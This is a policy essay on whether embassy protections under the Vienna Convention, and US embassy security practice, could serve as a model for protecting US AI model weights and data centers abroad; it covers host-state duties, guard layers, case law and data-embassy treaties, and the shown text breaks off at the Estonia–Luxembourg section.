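# Embassy security under the Vienna Convention as a model for protecting US-controlled AI models and computing abroad

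## What Article 22 requires of a host state

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations governs how countries treat one another's embassies. Nearly every state has joined it, and the Inter-American Juridical Committee's *Declaration on the Inviolability of Diplomatic Premises* (2022) counts 193 parties. Article 22 obliges each party to stay out of foreign embassies on its territory and to protect them from everyone else.

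No treaty with the reach of the Vienna Convention covers data centers. If a US company runs one of its most capable AI models in a data center in another country, someone has to protect the building against thieves, saboteurs and mobs, and perhaps against the local government too. The company can hire guards, but it cannot deploy police or soldiers there, and the US government cannot send them without the host's consent. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the host state, the country where the building stands. Diplomats have depended on host states in the same way for centuries, so embassy practice is an obvious source of guidance. How much guidance it offers depends on what the host state owes an embassy, and why.

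Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Compute means the specialized chips used to train and run models, and the data centers that house them. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. It requires a copy of the weights on the machines that do the work, so a data center abroad that serves a model to customers also holds the asset most worth stealing.

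Theft of a model's weights and destruction of its hardware are very different losses. A thief who copies the weights leaves the owner's copy intact, and the owner may not learn of the theft for months. Meanwhile, the thief can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can retrieve the copy. When a bomb or fire destroys the hardware, everyone notices at once. The owner loses money and computing capacity but can restore the model elsewhere from another copy. A police cordon gives good protection against a mob but very little against an employee who copies the weights onto a storage drive.

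### The text, paragraph by paragraph

Article 22 applies to the "premises of the mission". In the Centre for International Law's text of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), Article 1(i) defines these as the buildings, parts of buildings and attached land that a mission uses for its purposes, including the residence of its head. The mission need not own them, so a rented floor in an office tower counts. Whether a data center could count is a separate legal question that depends on what the mission would use it for.

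Paragraph 1 makes the premises inviolable, meaning that agents of the host state may not enter them without the consent of the head of mission, usually an ambassador. For consulates, a different treaty lets the authorities assume consent if a fire or other disaster calls for prompt action. But embassies have no exception for emergencies or for abuse of the premises, as Eileen Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (2009), an introductory note for the United Nations. A hard test of the rule came in London in 1984, when someone inside the Libyan mission shot and killed a policewoman in the street. Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and everyone in the building left the country under immunity.

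The Inter-American Juridical Committee reached the same conclusion after reviewing state practice. A host that suspects abuse can expel diplomats, or break relations and require the mission to close, but it cannot enter without consent. Police have occasionally entered anyway, but nearly all of those entries were brief or incidental, and the host governments did not try to justify them.

Extending Article 22's ban on entry without consent to data centers would be a lot to ask of a host state, because their battery rooms and diesel tanks are fire hazards that a fire brigade would want to be able to reach.

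Paragraph 2 places the host state under a special duty to take "all appropriate steps" to protect the premises against intrusion or damage and to prevent disturbance of the mission's peace or impairment of its dignity.

Paragraph 3 protects the premises, their furnishings, other property on them and the mission's vehicles from search, requisition (a government taking property for public use), and attachment or execution (a court freezing or seizing property to satisfy a debt or judgment). The International Law Commission, the body of UN legal experts that drafted the text, included this paragraph to make plain that even a court order does not permit entry, according to its *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958). Some had thought the paragraph redundant, since nobody can search a building without entering it. In the Commission's view, a process server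 may not even hand over a summons at the embassy door. If the mission rents its building, a court can still act against the landlord, provided that nobody has to go inside to do it.

An ordinary data center has none of these protections. A local judge can sign a warrant for the servers, and a local creditor can ask a court to freeze them.

Article 22 gives the host state two duties that can conflict. It must not intrude on an embassy, and it must protect the embassy from others who try to. A government that keeps its own police outside the gate still violates the article if it looks on while a crowd climbs over. The duty to protect does not permit entry either, so officers chasing intruders into an embassy still need the ambassador's consent. The host government is thus both the embassy's main protector and one of the parties it needs protection from. This double role matters more for a site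 holding valuable model weights than for most embassies, because the host's own intelligence service might want the weights.

Article 24 is a closer analogy for model weights than anything in Article 22. It makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable "wherever they may be", so the protection covers the information regardless of the room it is in. The International Law Commission explained that the host must respect this inviolability and keep other parties from infringing it, even when a member of the mission is carrying the papers outside the premises. The drafters thus saw guarding a building and guarding what someone could copy out of it as separate tasks.

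### An embassy is not foreign soil

A US embassy is not American territory, though many people believe that is why the host's police cannot enter it. Lawyers once explained diplomatic immunity in roughly this way, under what the International Law Commission called the "exterritoriality" theory, which treats the premises as a sort of extension of the sending state (the state that sends the mission). The Commission listed that theory among those that had influenced the law, but was itself guided by a different one.

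The land under an embassy remains the host state's territory and subject to its law, but the host gives up the power to enter the premises and enforce that law there. Diplomats must still respect local laws. The International Law Commission gave the example of a road-widening scheme affecting an embassy. Inviolability may let the embassy block the work, but the sending state ought to cooperate, and the host owes it compensation or another site.

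The Commission preferred the theory of functional necessity, which justifies immunities as what a mission needs to do its work. It relied on this theory to settle points that existing practice left unclear, while keeping in mind that a mission also represents its state. The Convention's preamble adopts the same reasoning, that privileges exist so that missions can perform their functions efficiently, not to benefit individuals. Article 3 lists those functions, including representing the sending state, protecting its nationals, negotiating, reporting home on local conditions and promoting friendly relations. Article 41 bars any use of the premises that is incompatible with those functions.

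The embassy comparison is most awkward for AI sites on this point. An embassy is immune because of its diplomatic functions, not because it is US territory, so a server hall would also need a function that calls for immunity. Selling inference to paying customers is not among the functions listed in Article 3. Embassy-like protection for such a site would need a different justification, and a host government willing to accept it.

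The reason states comply with the Convention is also hard to reproduce for data centers. Denza attributes much of the Convention's success to reciprocity. Every state both sends and receives missions, so its own diplomats abroad are "in a sense hostages" for its good behavior at home. A country that hosts American data centers may have nothing comparable at risk in the United States.

### More than ordinary policing, less than a guarantee

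Every government has some duty to keep order, which benefits banks and factories, but a host state owes an embassy more. The International Law Commission wrote that the host must take special measures "over and above those it takes to discharge its general duty of ensuring order". It owes this extra protection to the sending state itself, because the building serves as the headquarters of that state's mission. Neither the Commission nor the Convention specifies the measures. A police post at the gate that is enough in one capital may be far too little in another.

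The special duty does not guarantee that a mission will be safe. On September 11, 2012, crowds attacked the US embassy in Cairo, and attackers in Benghazi killed Ambassador J. Christopher Stevens and three other Americans. A legal analysis published the next day, Opinio Juris' *The Duty to Protect Diplomatic and Consular Premises* (2012), distinguished two ways in which Egypt or Libya might be responsible. A state is responsible for an attack that its own forces carry out or direct. It is also responsible, whoever the attackers were, if it failed to take all appropriate steps to stop them. Because that duty is "one of effort, not result", a successful break-in does not prove a violation, which depends on what the authorities knew and did.

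International lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, and its standard of care is due diligence. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's new project on due diligence, surveyed the idea for the Council of Europe's legal advisers in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025). Courts applied the standard to the protection of diplomats and consuls in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A state must use adequate means and do its utmost, and what that requires depends on the risk, the urgency, the available technology and the state's own capabilities. The International Court of Justice called the standard "stringent" in its recent advisory opinion on climate change, though Ridings notes that nobody has explained what a stringent standard requires that a lower one doesn't. The opinion concerned environmental harm, so it applies to embassies only by analogy.

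A host state's duty also depends on what it knows. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, traces two conditions to the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment. The state must know of the potential harm and must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it through reasonable action. On UNIDIR's reading, the Court later applied the same reasoning to the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran.

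Under a copy of this rule, a weak state could do its honest best to protect a data center, fail, and owe nothing. A host that does not know what a building contains, or who is targeting it, also has little reason to give it special protection. A company that does not tell the host about the powerful model in its rented data hall may gain some secrecy, but it weakens any later complaint that the police should have done more. Written warnings to the host government are probably the easiest way to increase its duty to protect a site.

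The owner has even less legal protection against theft over a network. Governments have agreed a norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber operations. UNIDIR describes the norm as voluntary, although some states argue that a binding rule exists. It applies once a state is aware of the operation or has received notice in good faith, and it does not require a state to monitor all the traffic in its territory. The host therefore has a much stronger duty to stop a crowd at the gate than to stop someone copying the weights from a rented server across town.

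### Weighing protection against protest

Protests outside embassies show how host states apply their duty to protect a mission's peace and dignity when it conflicts with their duty to respect freedom of assembly.

Police can hold back a violent crowd to protect an embassy from intrusion and damage without violating the right of peaceful assembly, which does not cover storming a building. Disturbing a mission's peace or impairing its dignity is harder to define. Völkerrechtsblog's *Protecting the VIP (Very Important Premises) at All Costs* (2025), by the legal researcher Kai Budelmann, draws on an Australian court's examples. Sustained chanting of slogans or marching back and forth to deter visitors could disturb a mission's peace. Burning the sending state's flag or dumping farm produce outside could impair its dignity. The host state largely decides how much is too much.

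In practice, governments seem to lean toward allowing protests. According to a paper on the Australian Human Rights Commission's website, parliaments are reluctant to prohibit demonstrations outside missions, and the Tehran judgment held Iran liable for failing to protect the embassy but did not treat the demonstrations themselves as unlawful. Denza describes national courts balancing the dignity of embassies against the right to demonstrate.

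Budelmann goes further, arguing that a host state cannot limit a peaceful assembly to protect a mission's peace and dignity. Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits such limits only on listed grounds, such as public safety and national security, and he argues that peace and dignity fit none of them. On his reading, the Covenant therefore conflicts with the Vienna Convention. He gives priority to the Covenant because it entered into force later (1976, against 1964) and because he regards it as the more specific rule on assemblies. Under his approach, police could still act against individuals, but not against the protest as a whole.

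I would not expect many foreign ministries to accept this, and the argument from specificity looks reversible.

Many foreign ministries would probably reject this. Article 21 covers every assembly anywhere, while Article 22(2) concerns only diplomatic missions, so it seems one could as easily call the Convention the special rule.

The dispute matters in practice for a data center, because a commercial building has no dignity in the diplomatic sense and residents may have fair complaints about its noise or water use. A company adapting Article 22(2) for an agreement with a host government would want the language on intrusion and damage, but the language on peace and dignity would mostly give police a reason to remove neighbors who protest.

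## How US embassies are guarded

The United States does not rely on Article 22 alone to protect its embassies. Some host governments have been unable or unwilling to do their part, so the State Department adds layers of its own, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Securing U.S. Diplomatic Facilities and Personnel Abroad* (2014). Someone breaking in from the street would meet the host country's police first, then locally hired guards, then a wall and a reinforced building. Deep inside, at many posts, a few US Marines watch over the classified material. (A post is an embassy, a consulate or another diplomatic office.)

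The U.S. Code makes the Secretary of State responsible for embassy security, including the local guards and the supervision of the Marines. The Secretary delegates the work to the State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security. Its agents abroad, the regional security officers, run security at each post and advise the chief of mission, who is usually the ambassador.

| Layer | Employer | Who gives the orders | Firearms | Main job |
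|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host police | Host government | Their own commanders | Depends on the country | Control crowds, respond to attacks and crime |
| Host-police reaction unit (some high-risk posts) | Host government, with US training and stipends | Their own commanders, working with the regional security officer | Yes | Reach the embassy within minutes of an attack |
| Local guards | Usually a private contractor | The contractor, under orders the regional security officer approves | Depends on host law and the post's policy | Check visitors and vehicles, raise the alarm, resist the first attack |
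| Regional security officer | State Department | Chief of mission | Yes | Plan and supervise the post's security |
| Marine Security Guards | US Marine Corps | Chief of mission, through the regional security officer | Yes, with rare exceptions | Control inner entrances, protect classified material |

The department sets the rules for these layers in its Foreign Affairs Manual and accompanying handbooks. It issued the following rules between 2001 and 2006 and may have changed some details since.

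A post's protection depends partly on its threat rating. Under the State Department's *Determining Required Security Measures* (2003), officials place each post in one of four categories, from low to critical, and publish the list twice a year. They consider political stability, the risk of mob violence or terrorism, and crime against staff and their homes. A low-threat post, for instance, would not normally get guards for staff housing. Each mission should also list the people, things and property it has to protect.

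Ratings of this kind would miss an important risk for a data center. They measure how violent a place is, but a thief who wants model weights might prefer a calm city with a capable intelligence service.

### Host police on the street

The host country's police form the outermost layer of security, and the State Department sizes the other layers to account for them. The department's rules on creating a local guard program open with *Scope and Authority* (2001), which begins with the host's duty of protection under the Vienna Convention. Under these rules, the host's support is a significant factor in the size and structure of the post's own guard force.

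Regional security officers should know exactly how many officers the host provides, where they stand, what weapons they carry, who supervises them and for how many hours a day. The State Department's *Types of Local Guard Programs* (2001) also requires the mission to work out how long the host's forces would take to arrive in an emergency, and whether that is fast enough. Much of the rest of the system exists to protect the embassy until they arrive. If the police need twenty minutes to reach the embassy, the guards, walls and Marines have to hold for twenty minutes. The operator of a data center could make the same estimate and check it with a drill.

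Host police stay under their own commanders, even when the host government assigns a unit to an embassy. The regional security officer usually exercises "professional oversight" of such a unit, and the post may pay the officers a stipend or give them food and shelter, according to the State Department's *Program Design and Approval* (2001). The department also wants any agreement on host-supplied guards to make the host government solely responsible for what the guards do or fail to do.

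The US government protects foreign missions in the United States and supplies bodyguards to some of their diplomats, and some governments treat reciprocity as a political issue. A US embassy that wants extra police from its host therefore has to consider whether the host will ask for the same in Washington, and must tell the State Department if that seems likely. The protection the US provides also gives the department something to bargain with. A company that wants a police post outside its data center can offer jobs, taxes or computing capacity, but it can't offer police protection in return.

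### Host-police reaction units

After the 2012 Benghazi attack, an official review found that some host governments at dangerous posts lacked the capacity to protect Americans. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security responded in 2014 with the Special Program for Embassy Augmentation and Response, or SPEAR, which trains host police to come to an embassy's aid.

The host government signs a letter committing officers solely to the unit. The United States trains them, lends them helmets, vests and vehicles, and pays them stipends. It also assigns each unit a full-time American mentor, usually a contractor. The mentors handpick the officers, according to *Mali's SPEAR Team*, an article from the American Foreign Service Association. The officers keep their ordinary police powers, which regional security officers see as an advantage. SPEAR units have arrested more than 30 people for violent crimes near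 US facilities.

The main evidence on whether this works is *Inspection of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Special Program for Embassy Augmentation* (2021), a report by the State Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. It covered 13 units in 12 countries, all but one of them in Africa. Inspectors concluded that 12 of the 13 units had improved the host's ability to respond to emergencies and protect staff at US facilities. The exception was the unit in Mauritania, which did not meet the program's operational requirements. The unit in the Democratic Republic of the Congo supplied only bodyguards.

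The inspectors based that conclusion on documents, interviews with department staff involved in the program, and questionnaires those staff filled in. People who run a program tend to think well of it, so I would give the figure of 12 out of 13 modest weight.

The units' record in actual emergencies is more persuasive. In March 2017, gunmen attacked a European Union site two blocks from the US embassy in Bamako, Mali, and eight members of the local unit arrived within ten minutes. In January 2019, the Nairobi unit fought al-Shabaab attackers at a hotel and office complex and killed at least two of them. Two of the unit's members suffered serious grenade wounds. In March 2020, the Tunis unit responded to a suicide bombing in front of the US embassy there. Most of these attackers were after other targets, so the cases are better evidence that the units will turn up and fight than that they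 could hold off an assault on an embassy.

The inspectors also found poor administration. They estimated that the department had lent the units about 47 vehicles, but its property system correctly recorded only 16. None of the 253 drivers had taken the required safety course. Contractors were doing work that the rules reserve for government employees. The guidance also set unrealistic goals for moving the units to embassy control.

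A more basic weakness is that the officers still work for the host government. The department gave up on units in Algeria and Burundi because the governments did not cooperate enough. In Mali, two members of the unit died in combat in 2022 after their parent National Guard unit called them up for a combat rotation, despite the commitment to supply dedicated officers.

SPEAR cost about $33 million a year at the time of the inspection, or roughly $2.5 million per unit, excluding host governments' spending on salaries. That is a small sum next to the cost of a large data center. By 2023 the program operated at more than a dozen embassies and was still growing, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). If a host government agreed, a company or the US government could plausibly pay for a similar unit near a cluster of AI sites to protect against gunmen and arsonists.

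### Local guards at the gate

The State Department requires posts to seek local guards first from the host government, which can provide police or other forces. If the host cannot provide enough coverage, the next choice is a contract with a private security firm. The last choice is to employ guards directly under individual contracts known as personal service agreements. This suits places where no suitable firm exists, perhaps because the host government bans private security companies.

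But posts should let host forces control access to a building, or inspect people and packages entering it, only when contract guards and direct hires are not an option. One likely reason is that whoever runs the gate sees every visitor, handles every bag and can deliberately let one through. The US would not want the host's intelligence service to have that job at an embassy or at a building that stores model weights.

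Most guard programs use contractors. The State Department describes it as US policy for missions to hire a qualified local firm for all the guard services they need. This is slightly at odds with the rule about asking the host first, but the two are compatible if the host mainly guards the street and the contractor guards the gate, which is roughly how the limit on access control divides their work.

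When an embassy contracts out its guarding, the firm recruits, screens and selects the guards, replaces those who don't work out, and takes on most of the liability, according to the State Department's guidance on guard contracts. With direct hires, the post does all of this itself. The weakness of contracting is that the firm checking the guards' backgrounds also has to fill shifts cheaply. To encourage American companies to bid, the US government treats their prices as 10 percent lower when comparing offers, under *Special requirements for the acquisition of local guard services overseas*, part of the department's purchasing rules. The guards these companies hire may still be local.

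Local guards check visitors, search cars, patrol the perimeter, protect staff at home and respond to alarms. In the most dangerous countries, some serve as an armed mobile force. The department expects them to give early warning and resist an attack, "thereby providing a first line of defense", but not to defeat a determined assault on their own.

Embassy guards mostly search what comes in, checking visitors and vehicles for weapons, explosives and other items the mission does not allow inside. To prevent theft from a data center, searching what goes out matters at least as much, since a pocket-sized storage device may be able to hold a model. Commercial data centers already search people as they leave in some cases, and a site holding valuable model weights would need to search everyone, including guards.

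Whether local guards carry guns depends on the post and the country. The regional security officer has to weigh the mission's policy, the host country's laws on weapons and deadly force, who would be liable for a shooting, and who would train the guards. Some governments allow only their police and military to have weapons, so local guards there cannot carry guns. Heavy or automatic weapons are usually only for bodyguards and certain high-threat situations.

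The host government also has a say in whether the guard force exists. A post must formally notify it before creating or maintaining a local guard force, unless the guards work only inside the post's buildings or grounds, for example operating a metal detector in the lobby. A data center without special legal status would probably not get this exception, because local licensing law would apply to its guards indoors as well as outside.

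Another group of local staff does surveillance detection, which means watching for people who may be studying the embassy to plan an attack. They pay special attention to routes that employees commonly use and places from which an attacker could observe the building. The department considers this work important enough to have its own staff and management. Host forces normally do not do it, though the host government must agree to it. It may be one of the easier practices to copy for data centers, since anyone planning a raid on one also needs to learn its routines.

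### Walls, distance and construction

Guards can slow a gunman, but distance matters most against a truck bomb because blast pressure falls steeply as you move away from the explosion. Embassy designers therefore try to leave open ground between the building and the nearest place a vehicle can reach. The original US rule, which Congress wrote in 1999 after the bombings of the embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, required 100 feet (about 30 meters) between a new building and the edge of its site but allowed waivers.

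Distance doesn't depend on an employer or commander, and it protects a site at night and during a strike. It is very hard to add later. A company that rents a hall in a city-center building gets whatever distance the landlord left, which is a reason to consider the site before choosing which models to put there.

Embassies can be compromised during construction. In the 1980s, the United States found listening devices in the structure of its new Moscow embassy. For major projects, the State Department appoints a site security manager, who monitors the guards and tells the regional security officer if any break their orders. Local guards control the gates for construction workers and materials, and cleared American guards may monitor the local guards' performance. Posts can add guards where the local workers have only limited clearance. The department gives particular attention to controlled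 access areas, where staff store or discuss classified information.

The same logic applies to a data center under construction. Anyone who can alter the cabling, locks or power equipment before the servers arrive may not need to break in later.

### The regional security officer

The regional security officer coordinates these layers, working with local guards, Marines, surveillance teams and the host country's officials. The officer manages the security programs, which protect sensitive information as well as people and buildings, writes emergency plans and is the ambassador's main adviser on security. Under sample orders from the State Department (2001), only this officer can authorize changes to the guards' general orders, and must do so in writing.

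Part of the regional security officer's job is to make up for the lack of a single chain of command. Host police answer to the host government, contract guards to their firm, and Marines to the Marine Corps on discipline. The officer can give orders to some of them but has to persuade the others. Responsibility at an AI site would be similarly divided among the model's owner, the data center operator, a guard company and the local police. Someone would need the authority to settle disputes, such as when the operator wants a repair crew in the server hall and the model's owner does not.

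Washington can also send help. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security has mobile teams that train staff and guards at high-threat posts, protect ambassadors and assist with evacuations. In conflict zones, where the host can't or won't provide enough security, specially trained agents lead contract guards and bodyguard teams. In extreme situations, regional military commanders can provide combat-equipped Marines from Fleet Anti-Terrorism Security Teams. Companies can't call on these forces to protect their data centers, and the host government would have to agree to any deployment.

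### Marines at the inner post

Many people picture Marines defending an embassy's outer wall. Their normal work is inside, and much of it concerns information.

Marines guard US embassies under a statute that lets Navy personnel, who for this purpose include Marines, serve at diplomatic posts under the chief of mission's direct operational control. The State Department signed an agreement on this with the Defense Department in 1967 and a more detailed one with the Marine Corps in January 2001. According to the State Department's *Marine Security Guard (MSG) Program* (2004), the regional security officer supervises the Marine detachment from day to day, decides what it should guard and writes its orders, but only the Marine Corps can discipline its people. In urgent cases, if the detachment commander is unavailable, the regional security officer can take a Marine off duty until the Corps has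 dealt with the matter.

The guards' written orders must cover access control at certain entrances, the use of deadly and non-lethal force, and checks that staff have properly secured classified material. Marines escort workers without clearances in and near controlled access areas, and inspect those areas for signs that someone has broken in or planted a device. They temporarily control these areas during repairs or emergencies. Special orders cover how they should protect classified material, or destroy it where appropriate, during events such as riots and evacuations.

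The rules generally bar Marine guards from working outside US diplomatic property, supervising civilian guards, or filling in as receptionists or couriers. The regional security officer must make sure that the detachment commander does not control the combinations to safes and vaults holding classified material. An AI site could easily separate guarding from access in the same way by making sure that nobody on the guard force holds the encryption keys to the model weights.

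A US embassy notifies the host government that its Marine guards have at least the status of administrative and technical staff, which makes them immune from prosecution in the host's courts. A private guard who shot an intruder at a data center would have no such immunity and could be prosecuted in those courts.

Marines are the embassy protection closest to what a server hall holding model weights would need, because their orders are to treat even authorized visitors as possible thieves or spies. An escort can see a technician open a cabinet or plug in a device, but cannot see someone copying files over the network from another building. Marines would therefore be useful at an AI site only alongside controls on the machines themselves.

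### People and money

Americans plan and supervise embassy security, but they are a small share of the people who carry it out. The United States had about 285 diplomatic facilities in 2014. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security had about 2,000 special agents, of whom nearly 800 worked in regional security offices at more than 250 posts. That is about three agents per post, and since large or dangerous posts have more, many others must have only one or two. A 2009 count put the bureau's whole workforce at more than 34,000, roughly 90 percent of them contractors.

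The research group START counted 521 attacks on US embassies, consulates or diplomatic staff in 92 countries between 1970 and 2012. The attacks killed nearly 500 people.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) puts the Trump administration's request for the two diplomatic security accounts at $6.11 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Worldwide Security Protection, the bureau's main operating budget, would get $4.14 billion, 10.1 percent more than the year before. The other account, which pays for building and maintaining embassies, would fall by 2.2 percent to $1.97 billion. The bureau protects more than 70,000 US government personnel abroad, so the request amounts to roughly $87,000 per person.

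The request would fund better counterintelligence, facility security and work on insider risk, all of which matter for protecting model weights. It would also fund a permanent US presence in Syria and Libya.

Congress had not enacted any of this, or any of the 12 annual spending bills, by November 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The House passed a bill in July with $6.15 billion for the two accounts, slightly more than the administration wanted. Senate Appropriations Committee chair Susan Collins released a Senate version of the State Department bill on November 16, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law was funding the government until December 11, largely at the previous year's levels, which were $5.77 billion for diplomatic security.

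Funding for embassy security has tended to rise after attacks. Congress spent heavily after the Beirut bombings of 1983 and 1984, then cut back sharply in the 1990s. The official review of the 1998 bombings in Kenya and Tanzania suggested that those cuts had helped leave the embassies vulnerable. Large, sudden increases are also hard to spend well. A company might be even more prone to this pattern, since years without a known theft would make the guards look like an unnecessary expense.

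## Finding out which legal protection an AI data center abroad can have

A US company that builds a data center abroad has, by default, no more legal protection than a foreign-owned hotel or factory. Any further protection has to come from a treaty, a local law or a contract. The choice among these also affects matters such as whether Americans may guard the site and how much notice the company gets before it has to leave.

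A private company can't get embassy protection for its data center by calling it part of the US embassy, and this would be difficult even for the US government.

### Why a company's data center is not part of an embassy

Under Article 1(i) of the Vienna Convention, a building counts as mission premises only if it is used for the purposes of a state's diplomatic mission. A company can own the building, since a mission can rent its premises, but a company has no mission of its own. It therefore has no head of mission, appointed by a state, who could grant or refuse the police permission to enter.

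The servers that run an embassy's own email easily pass this test. A small AI system that embassy staff use to translate documents or draft reports probably would too. The test becomes harder to pass when the same machines also serve paying customers.

A lawyer for the company might cite Article 3, whose open-ended list of diplomatic functions includes, in the Centre for International Law's text, developing "economic, cultural and scientific relations" between the two states. An American AI service arguably does that, but so does a car factory or a bank branch, and neither is considered an embassy. Missions usually promote trade by negotiating and helping exporters, and leave the exporting to companies. Article 42 also bars diplomats from doing business for personal profit. It applies to individuals, so it would not by itself stop a government from selling computing services, but it suggests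 that the drafters wanted to keep diplomacy and commerce apart.

If the US government owned and staffed the site and gave it some diplomatic purpose, Article 12 would require the host's express consent, in advance, for any mission office outside the embassy's locality. Developers tend to build large data centers where land and electricity are cheap, often far from the capital.

Putting the servers inside the existing embassy compound would avoid Article 12 but conflict with Article 41(3), which bars uses incompatible with the mission's functions. The host still could not enter, but Article 11 would let it limit the mission to a size it considers reasonable and normal. It could also refuse officials of a particular category, so long as it does not discriminate between countries. A host could plausibly use Article 11 to turn away a large team of data center technicians.

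AI data centers can also be far too large for an embassy, which could hold a few racks of servers for its own use. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* described a plan to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia over five years, using 500 megawatts of power.

### When the host objects

The Convention does not explain how a building becomes mission premises. The International Court of Justice considered this question in a case about a building in Paris.

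French investigators suspected that Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, had bought property in France with stolen public money. On September 28 and October 3, 2011, they seized his luxury cars at and near 42 avenue Foch. On October 4, Equatorial Guinea's embassy told France that it had used the building for diplomatic purposes for years, and paper signs marking it as embassy premises appeared there the same day. France rejected the claim a week later. Its investigators searched the building in February 2012, and a judge attached it that July. Eight days later, the embassy announced that its offices were now in the building.

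In *Equatorial Guinea v. France*, the International Court of Justice (2020) ruled by nine votes to seven that the disputed building had never become mission premises. If a host state promptly objects to the sending state's choice of building, and the objection is neither arbitrary nor discriminatory, the building does not become mission premises and Article 22 does not protect it.

The Court started from Article 2, under which states set up missions by mutual consent. It then noted that a host can declare a diplomat unwelcome at any time without giving reasons, but has no equivalent power over a building. If the sending state could choose premises on its own, the host would have to protect them against its will or break off diplomatic relations, and even after a break it would have to keep protecting them.

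Equatorial Guinea had argued that a mission needs no consent for offices in the embassy's own locality, because Article 12 requires consent only for offices elsewhere. The Court disagreed. It found it unsurprising that Article 12 requires consent for distant offices, since the host would probably have to make special security arrangements for them. It also noted that Germany, South Africa and Brazil require prior approval of embassy buildings, that France had listed 11 other states with similar practices, and that nobody seemed to have objected to these practices.

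Two of the Court's reasons for finding France's objection fair would also help a host country that wanted to refuse embassy status to a data center. First, France was running a criminal investigation that might require more searches of the building. A host could similarly argue that its police, courts and tax inspectors may need access to a large commercial site. Second, Equatorial Guinea already had a recognized embassy elsewhere in Paris, so the refusal did not deprive it of one. The United States already has embassies in most countries where its companies would want to build, and refusing to recognize a data center would not affect those embassies.

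The host can object without a published procedure and without consulting the sending state first. Under Article 21, it must still help a foreign government find the premises its mission needs, but a mission does not need a commercial data center.

The vote was close, and the dissenters had a serious argument. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bhandari* finds no basis in the treaty or its drafting history for a test that in effect requires the host's consent. In his view, a building becomes mission premises when the sending state notifies the host and actually uses it for the mission, which Equatorial Guinea had done by July 27, 2012. This test would help a government whose host was obstructing a real embassy, but not an AI company, because a hall that sells inference isn't used for a diplomatic mission.

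France had also argued that a building must actually be in use for the mission, but the Court did not need to decide that point once it had accepted France's objection. A host's silence may therefore not be enough to give a server hall embassy status, so a written agreement is much safer.

### Could model weights count as embassy archives?

Article 24 may look more promising because it would protect a mission's archives even in a commercial data center. Whether model weights could count as archives depends on who owns them and what they are for.

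If the State Department owned a model and an embassy ran it to process its own reports, the weights would be government files held by the mission for official work, which is a reasonable description of an archive. The Convention does not define the term, but the separate 1963 treaty on consulates does, and its definition includes films, tapes, ciphers and codes as well as papers. The model's inputs and outputs would be easier to classify because they would contain the embassy's own correspondence.

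A company's weights are a harder case, even if the embassy is a customer. The mission would have a license to use the model, but the weights would remain the company's commercial property, and the same copy might also be serving a bank. Treating that copy as an archive of the mission would require a very broad reading of "archive."

The words "of the mission" also limit the protection of government-owned weights. In *Bancoult (No 3)* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks could be used as evidence, partly because nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the files of the US embassy in London rather than another part of the US government. By the same reasoning, weights that the Defense Department kept in a foreign data center would not be embassy archives merely because the US government owned them. Other rules might help, since foreign government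 property is generally immune from seizure by courts while it serves non-commercial purposes. But that immunity doesn't keep intruders out of the building or oblige the host country to guard it.

Making only some of the disks in a commercial hall inviolable would also be difficult in practice. The host's police could enter with a warrant and take the others, but they would have to rely on the operator to tell them which disks were inviolable.

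Estonia faced much the same uncertainty when it wanted to keep copies of government databases abroad. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, law professor Ian Walden doubted that the Vienna Convention's rules would be enforceable in such a case, and much would depend on whether the host country treated a server rack as equivalent to a consular post. Estonia's representative Laura Kask said the country did not want to be the first to find out in court, so it negotiated a separate treaty.

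### The substitutes compared

Several kinds of agreement could give an overseas AI site some of the protection that Article 22 gives embassies. The table shows what each offers in its usual form.

| Instrument | Who must be party | Are host agents kept out? | Must the host protect the site? | Are foreign guards allowed? | How does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-embassy treaty (Estonia–Luxembourg 2017, Monaco–Luxembourg 2021) | Both governments | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes, to the standard the host applies to itself | The Estonian treaty has no provision for them | 24 months' notice in the Estonian treaty |
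| Bahrain's 2018 cloud law | Bahrain alone, which decides which foreign states benefit | No, but foreign law governs foreign customers' data | Ordinary policing only | Under ordinary local law | Bahrain can amend or repeal it |
| Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law | Saudi Arabia and a guest country, plus an approved operator for some hubs | Intended for the most protected hubs | Depends on the agreement with the guest country | Depends on that agreement | Up to 120 days for termination |
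| Status-of-forces agreement | Both governments | Often, on agreed bases | Usually some duty to cooperate on security | Yes, US forces | Varies; one year's notice in NATO's |
| Investment treaty | Both governments; the company can sue | No | Yes, with reasonable care | Under ordinary local law | Often one year's notice, with existing investments covered for ten more |
| Contract with export-license conditions | Company and host government or local partner; the US government sets the license conditions | Only if the host agrees | Only if the host agrees | Only if local law allows | By its terms, or if the license ends |

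None of these gives a company all the protections of an embassy. The data-embassy treaty comes closest on inviolability, and the status-of-forces agreement is the only one that normally comes with armed Americans.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A data embassy is a data center in one country that another country governs or controls to some degree. Estonia and Luxembourg created the first by treaty on June 20, 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), a bill before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the treaty's full text and a government memorandum explaining it.

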